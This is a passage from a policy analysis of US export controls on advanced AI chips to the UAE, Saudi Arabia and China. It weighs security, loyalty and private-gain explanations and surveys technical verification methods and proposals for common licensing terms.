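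Relations with Beijing may also have affected how quickly Washington acted. Days before the rule was issued, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of supplying China. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the new rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges.

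### The January 2026 rule for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased access for China, which would be among the last countries to benefit if loyalty decided everything. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for many chips going there. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which the top controlled class begins. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not.

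An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to meet detailed terms, including these:

- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and no barred user may reach them remotely.
- BIS receives a list of remote customers from China and seven other places, as well as a description of the buyer's site security and customer checks.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
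- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips to confirm their specifications.
- Sales to China will not delay American orders, and their total computing power will be no more than half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for the same product.

A safety regime could use several of these terms, though it should have laboratories test the models as well as the chips. BIS had published security terms in January but applied none of them to approved UAE buyers in July. G42 can now buy the best American chips under fewer published terms than Alibaba must meet to buy older ones.

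A defender could reply that regulators should ask more of a rival than of a partner, and that China's military is a greater danger to the United States than the UAE's. That reply is fair under the national-security rationale, but it is weaker for customer checks, because American officials worried about who might use G42's chips long before the UAE helped against Iran.

Trade bargaining and revenue explain the decision to relax export review for H200 chips to China better than either risk or loyalty. BIS did not claim that Chinese buyers had become safer. It cited the need to keep the United States technologically ahead as a reason, and Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying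 by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington also imposed a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

There is also some doubt about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

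Selling only older chips helps keep China behind, but it does less for safety. An H200 can still train the same dangerous model after Nvidia releases a better chip, although society may have better defences against that model by then.

The rule is also uneven. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to Alibaba in Hangzhou case by case, but it still presumes denial if Alibaba wants them for a data centre in Dubai, even though American officials could probably inspect the Dubai site more easily.

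The January policy still appears to be in force, but few chips are being shipped under it. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under import licences from Beijing, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James reports that the US allows each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as in G42's first approval, though the H200 is a weaker model than the chips approved for G42.

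Beijing has restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and by November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October but has since stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

### Sudan and surveillance

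Export conditions based on safety would also depend on how the buyer behaves. Senate Banking Democrats write that members of Congress pointed to credible reporting and evidence that the UAE was still arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting Sudan's army since 2023 in a conflict that has killed more than 150,000 people. The UAE denies arming the group. The State Department nevertheless approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE on 13 May 2025, two days before Trump helped unveil the Abu Dhabi AI campus.

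The Democrats' report is partisan, and it takes this claim from a press release by House Democrats. It does not allege that anyone has used American AI chips in Sudan. But if the claim is true, the UAE has passed weapons to a force that the weapons' suppliers had not approved, which raises concerns about diversion as well as misuse. In that case, BIS should have sought more information before it exempted the Emirati armed forces from chip licensing. BIS did not mention Sudan in the July rule.

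The surveillance allegation concerns G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, more directly. He used to run the messaging app ToTok, which American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to a New York Times report that the Senate Banking Democrats quote. The Democrats do not include a response from Xiao or G42. The allegation gives regulators a specific reason, unrelated to China, to ask about surveillance, although the episode predates the chip deals and so cannot show how G42 uses its computing power now.

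In public, American officials made detailed demands about G42's Chinese suppliers and none about Sudan or ToTok, though they may have raised those two subjects privately. Conditions designed to prevent misuse would have addressed what the Emirati state might do with the chips at least as much as who made G42's servers.

### World Liberty Financial

Private gain is a third possible explanation, and it would make both risk and loyalty secondary. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and his sons were co-founders.

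Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, an investment company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty for $500 million. About $187 million reportedly went to Trump family companies up front, and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. Senate Banking Democrats base this account largely on a Wall Street Journal investigation published in January 2026. They add that Xiao and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board, and that another executive became its chief strategic adviser while still working for G42.

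World Liberty announced a second deal in May 2025, in which MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer takes in a dollar for each token, usually puts the money in safe assets and keeps the interest. The Democrats cite a Bloomberg calculation that $2 billion would earn $80 million a year at 4 per cent, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. The issuer earns interest for as long as someone holds the tokens, and Binance still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025.

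Senator Elizabeth Warren says Trump made $263 million in connection with the sale of the 49 per cent stake, and she calls the July rule corrupt. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, according to the Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post relayed. CNBC wrote in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* that nothing in the rule shows that these dealings influenced the Commerce Department. The Senate Democrats include no response from World Liberty, G42 or MGX, and they say only that the administration's decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

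Some later events fit that possibility. The UAE obtained a status that Saudi Arabia has not, and BIS promised MGX favourable treatment without giving a reason. Other events fit it badly. G42 waited ten months after the World Liberty deal for its first approval, while Lutnick reportedly held back licences to secure investments in the United States. Humain received permission for the same number of chips on the same day as G42, although the Democrats allege no comparable Saudi payment. Some of the ten policy steps the Democrats list, such as dropping the Diffusion Rule, also benefited many other countries.

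Official motives such as investment, the war and competition with China, together with pressure from chip companies, can explain most of the Gulf policy, though they explain the promise to MGX least well. An official could also favour the UAE for several reasons at once. The payments make the official reasons harder to trust, because the president's family gained from a deal with the man who chairs the largest Emirati buyer.

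### Two buyers with equal security

A hypothetical case shows where the risk and loyalty explanations differ. Two companies in the same country each apply for 20,000 GB300s. They have identical data centres and accept the same customer screening and inspections. Company A has no Chinese connections. Company B's parent owns 10% of a Chinese AI developer and uses Huawei equipment in a mobile network, but there is none in Company B's data centre.

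Two companies with equal security can still pose different risks. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone inside Company A will try to leak a model to China, and a 10 per cent chance at Company B. If security stops half of all attempts at both companies, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 per cent at A and 5 per cent at B. An official who cares only about risk therefore has a good reason to treat them differently.

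Now suppose Company B agrees to permanent on-site inspectors, and only a tenth of attempts then succeed. Its chance of a leak falls to 1 per cent, the same as A's. The official should now treat the two companies alike. An official who still refuses B is probably judging something other than the risk of a leak.

| Explanation | Company B as it is | Company B with resident inspectors | Company A if it trains dangerous models carelessly |
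|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ties are a security risk | More safeguards or a sale of the stake first | Approval | Probably approval |
| Chips should win partners | Approval in exchange for dropping the ties | The same bargain | Approval |
| Washington tests loyalty | Refusal | Refusal | Approval |
| Private gain | Depends on B's dealings with officials or their families | The same | Depends on A's dealings |
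| Safety regime | More safeguards first | Approval if its models are safe | Refusal or strict limits |

Some people who see Chinese ties as a security risk would still refuse Company B, because insiders might deceive even resident inspectors. Their position is reasonable if they can say what evidence would change their minds. Supporters of chip diplomacy might offer B better terms than A, since A is already on the American side. The Gulf governments' experience suggests that B would sell its Chinese stake if the chips were worth more than the stake, and keep the Huawei mobile network if Washington did not object.

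The last column is the most useful for the safety argument because only the safety regime clearly bars Company A. No public case shows Washington turning down a friendly buyer because the buyer might train or use AI recklessly.

### Records that would settle the question

BIS could publish the terms of the November 2025 licences without sensitive details about the sites. Outsiders could then see whether the terms included incident reports or limits on surveillance, and how much they concerned China. The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the UAE would show whether any such terms survived the July rule.

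Records of decisions would show more than the terms do about whether the conditions follow risk or loyalty. Refusing chips to a close partner with weak security, or approving them for a company that kept its Chinese ties but added safeguards, would be good evidence that risk matters. If BIS's files contained neither kind of decision, and friendly buyers with poor security regularly got chips, the critics would have a strong case. Testing the allegation of private gain would require different records, such as drafts of the July rule and any messages about MGX among the company, the White House and the Commerce Department.

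ABC News reports that one Senate proposal would let lawmakers review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, which could give Congress some of this information about China. Such a review would not cover G42, which currently needs no licence for its chips. BIS must decide by 6 April 2027 whether to extend G42's approval, and it could publish its reasons then. An extension based on inspection results would support the risk explanation much better than one based only on who owned the company's shares.

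## Whether technical checks could replace political trust

A seller that cannot see how a buyer uses its chips has to guess, and the buyer's foreign policy is one of the few clues. If the seller could check how the chips were used, it could offer the same terms to Microsoft, G42 and a Malaysian start-up, and would have less reason to ask about their political loyalties. People who see Chinese ties as a security risk doubt that checks would be reliable enough, because an operator that wants to cheat controls the building where the chips are kept. Critics of political alignment tests need checks to work at least fairly well, because they have little else to propose in place of loyalty.

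Regulators currently know little about where chips go. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by consultants who advise data centres on export rules, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China by the end of 2025. Such a wide range suggests nobody was tracking the chips after they were sold.

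### What an outsider can check now

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Checking a random sample would keep the work short. If G42 declared the serial numbers of 35,000 chips and 350 of them (1 per cent) were missing, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one was missing. If 5 per cent were missing, a sample of 60 would give the same chance. The method fails if the operator learns the sample in advance or can fake a chip's identity.

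Between visits, a chip could prove its location by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close. A chip in Abu Dhabi can answer a server in Dubai within a few milliseconds, while an answer from Shanghai would take at least 40. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But a chip in Abu Dhabi would still pass this test if a Chinese company were renting it.

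Checking customers is harder. Cloud companies already record who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but a customer that one company refuses can go to another, or split its order among several so that each part looks small. It can also rent through a shell company, which is why Crowell & Moring advise exporters to trace who ultimately owns each buyer. Software can help spot large training runs from power use and network traffic. In one test it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

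Inspectors can also compare a site's locks, staff checks and network design with a written standard. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights, the third of which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. But Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, so a standard strict enough to keep out Chinese intelligence would then have excluded the American companies as well as G42.

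The most ambitious proposals build the check into the chip. A chip could count its own operations, or use a sealed area of its circuitry to prove which program it had run without revealing the data. Nvidia's H100 has such an area, but in the versions Ansari reviewed, it could not yet cover many chips working together, as large training runs require. Ansari cites an estimate that a full metering system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chipmakers began now, the system would be in wide use between 2032 and the end of 2034.

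| What the seller wants to know | Check | Readiness, as Ansari judged it in April 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Inspection | Usable now | Events between visits |
| Where is a given chip? | Timed replies | Near term | Who is using it |
| Who is the customer? | Identity and ownership checks | Near term | Shell companies and split orders |
| How much does each customer use? | Billing and usage records | Usable now | The operator's own use, or false records |
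| Is someone training a large model? | Power and traffic patterns | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Disguised training |
| What exactly did the chips compute? | Meters and proofs inside the chip | Needs research | Physical tampering by a capable state |

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access could often do without the more advanced tools that are not yet available, and they expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well too. A Gulf government that wanted to prove its good faith could therefore offer a lot of assurance today by letting inspectors in.

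Technical checks work best against offences that do damage gradually, such as chip diversion. Each diverted chip is a small loss among thousands, and inspectors who find chips missing can stop the next delivery. But inspectors cannot undo the theft of model weights, so there is still a case for considering a buyer's ties when the buyer will host valuable models, even if inspectors visit often.

Technical checks also offer little protection against careless training. A safety regime most needs tests of whether a model is dangerous, but Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. Political loyalty cannot make up for this weakness, because a buyer can be friendly with Washington and still train models carelessly.

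### What a licence let BIS demand

The best public evidence of how American export terms apply inside a Gulf computer centre comes from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. Its *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024), written partly to satisfy export licences, covers two systems and bans military, intelligence and weapons work. The university screens outside users against the US government's combined list of restricted parties. On the larger system, researchers may work only in named fields, such as desalination and climate science, and project leaders must report to the university's computing laboratory at least every three months.

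KAUST lists China and Russia among the countries whose organisations and citizens may have access, subject to the screening, the banned uses and any further licence terms. The larger system uses ordinary processors, so BIS probably set stricter terms for AI chips. Still, these rules mostly concern who a user is and what they are doing, which an operator can check without assessing Saudi foreign policy.

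The Commerce Department approved Alvarez & Marsal as an outside security consultant for KAUST's newer AI system. Alvarez & Marsal's paper recommends more such monitoring and discloses the firm's interest. The terms for Saudi chips also included an alignment condition. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reports that the negotiators discussed where to store the chips, who could use them and which network they would join. It also reports that the United States explicitly prohibited Chinese equipment in the data centres. Saudi Arabia was willing to accept safeguards but set limits on them.

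BIS could demand all this because the buyer needed a licence, and breaching its terms would have legal consequences. Approved buyers in the UAE no longer need one, so BIS can't use licence terms to require reports from them or place a monitor in their buildings. Just Security argues that this leaves the US government with less visibility and legal authority, which could make it harder to protect model weights in the Gulf.

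Several controls remain. Part 744 of the export regulations still applies to approved buyers, and Chinese-owned companies still need a licence for advanced chips, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms. BIS also keeps its export control officer in the UAE. But the Federal Register notice does not specify a number of inspections or grant a right to enter G42's data centres, so it is hard to judge how much one officer can do across a campus with room for tens of thousands of chips.

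The July rule weakened some of these remaining controls. It lifted restrictions in part 744 on supplying goods for missile and drone projects in the UAE, and on Americans who support such projects. According to Skadden, companies that join the approved list will also have to make fewer mandatory filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. The US government will therefore have less information about these companies' investments as well as their chips.

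Exporters are now responsible for much of the checking, and Baker McKenzie (2026) advises them to keep watching for signs of diversion. But chipmakers and server companies earn money from each sale, and they usually know less about a data centre's customers than its operator does.

BIS now has better legal means to supervise Humain than it has to supervise G42, because Saudi buyers still need licences. This would be odd if licence requirements had been set on security grounds, since G42 is the company with the long history of Chinese suppliers.

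### Chinese customers after the November rule

Just Security warned in July that the limits on Chinese remote access were gone. This is now only partly true, because the November rule restored a weaker limit.

A licence could ban Chinese customers altogether and require regular proof that the data centre had none. The November rule lets a data centre provide up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, which is a peak of 750,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would perform just under 10^25 operations in a year. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about twice as many.

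The limit would therefore stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one Emirati data centre, but not from training a smaller model. It would also do little to stop a company from adapting an existing model, which Ansari notes typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. Several Chinese companies could rent from separate operators, each staying below the limit. To notice this, BIS would need usage records from all the operators, and G42 no longer has the licence that would have been the obvious means of demanding its records.

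The rule may also face a legal challenge, given BIS's earlier view that renting out computing power is not an export. Senator McCormick's office (2025) quoted sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act saying BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, says more cautiously that existing controls do not clearly reach rented chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). FDD Action was still campaigning for it in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

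BIS tied its November requirement to the chips in the data centre rather than to the rental itself, and a court may accept that. If it does not, the limits on Chinese remote access would again be largely gone for approved Emirati buyers.

### Who holds leverage once the chips are installed

The United States can refuse to export chips, but once they are delivered, its main threat is to withhold the next generation. After a dispute with the US government, G42 could keep using its GB300s for years, but it would fall behind companies that could still buy newer chips.

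The threat to withhold future chips is useful against a buyer that wants to stay near the AI frontier. It is much less useful in an emergency, because refusing to sell chips in 2028 would not stop a dangerous training run in 2027. Engineers have proposed chips that need a new electronic permit from time to time and slow to 1 per cent of their normal performance without one. Ansari judges that such controls still need research, and expects many states to reject them because they would give one government power over another's infrastructure.

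BIS may believe it already has some legal power over installed chips. In its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies, it told "bona fide operators" of data centres that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips. That wording implies that BIS could later order them to stop, though Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it did not define a bona fide operator. To enforce such an order inside an Emirati data centre, BIS would need help from the local authorities or from the companies that supply parts, software and repairs.

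Washington has much quicker control over services that American companies run. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the government ordered an American AI developer on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most capable models. The developer could not reliably tell its customers' nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide the same day. By July it had begun to restore access to vetted users, and the order was in litigation.

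Alvarez & Marsal use the episode to recommend that buyers keep computing power on their own sites, where a foreign government cannot cut it off so easily. By the same reasoning, the seller keeps more control if the computing power is not on the buyers' own sites. Under the split reported in 2025, American companies would receive four-fifths of the chips going to the UAE, and Washington could give those companies orders directly. Washington has the least control over the fifth that G42 would own and the chips that the Emirati government buys for itself, so political trust matters most for those chips.

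The UAE gains leverage too. Once American companies have built data centres there and sold the capacity, a dispute would cost them money, and they would probably lobby against cutting off the country's chip supply. Just Security expects the July rule to increase Emirati influence over American AI policy. This leverage is one reason to agree on inspections before the chips are delivered, when the buyer has the most to gain from accepting them.

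### Four ways to set common terms

The easiest step would be for the Commerce Department to publish its security terms for G42 and Humain, as Soliman urged in his memo for the Middle East Institute. He wants all "trusted partners" to follow the same rules on site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. Publication would leave the political test in place, because a country would first have to count as a trusted partner. But it would make the test easier to see, since a company that met every published term and still got no chips could ask why. An Emirati applicant cannot do that now. Greenberg Traurig (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what a request to join the approved list must contain.

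Certifying data centres could go further. Alvarez & Marsal favours an approach in which the government would define the results a site must achieve, such as controlled access and no diversion, and independent assessors would check them. The strictness would depend on the risk. The firm estimates that a typical large programme starting from nothing would need 12 to 36 months to qualify, and that qualifying would cost less than 10% of its total spending. The scarcest resource would be people who understand both export law and AI security.

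A certificate would remove the political test only if it were enough on its own to obtain chips. The abandoned Diffusion Rule went partway by approving operators, but BIS would still have asked them about their foreign dealings. Alvarez & Marsal would also have assessors examine foreign influence and scrutinise government-backed programmes more closely. Both can be fair measures of risk. But if an assessor could fail a Saudi site because of the kingdom's friendship with Beijing, without showing how that endangered the site, the political test would become part of certification. Published criteria, a right of appeal, and assessors whom the data centre did not choose or pay would make it harder to fail a site for political reasons.

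In February 2026, G42 announced that it intended to build its own scheme, the Assurance Compute Framework. The framework would verify where American chips are and who controls them, continuously show how customers use them, and track computing work with cryptography. It would run inside G42's existing "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of access controls, staff checks and monitoring that the company says it developed with guidance from both governments. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes the State Department's Jacob Helberg as calling the framework a potential model "on a voluntary basis" that could give American policymakers "total transparency".

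Senate Banking Democrats object that G42 is setting standards for its own purchases. G42 can answer that American officials helped with the underlying system and that companies often design security that regulators later approve. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a G42 press release, says the system was approved under Commerce Department guidelines. Alvarez & Marsal also praises the system, but members of the firm's team helped design it while working elsewhere.

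Whether the framework could replace political trust depends less on who wrote the rules than on who can discover a breach. If American officials received the chips' replies to location checks directly and could inspect without G42's permission, the framework might replace a good deal of trust. If they saw only a display that G42 controlled, they would be trusting G42 to report on itself. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, warns that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. As announced, G42's framework is voluntary and promises regulators "structured engagement channels" without specifying a right to inspect. If Washington accepted those terms from G42 but not from an equally secure company in a less friendly country, it would still be applying a political test, and the framework would hide it.

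Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to removing the need for political trust. Participating states would register each advanced chip, track it from owner to owner and audit sellers at random. Belfield thinks reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be enough to start the register. A country's access to chips would eventually depend on an international agency certifying how it regulates AI, and a country that failed could try again. Unlike the other three proposals, this one would cover dangerous AI training as well as chip diversion.

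Political considerations could still shape the agency's membership and the choice of inspectors. The United States and its partners make advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so they could ignore a certificate they disliked. Belfield expects complaints that the agreement divides the world unfairly, and names the UAE and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. He also thinks such institutions could take years or decades to build.

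The United States would have to meet the same standard for the agreement to be neutral. Belfield counted Executive Order 14110 among the first steps towards an American system that such an agency could certify. President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal appeared.
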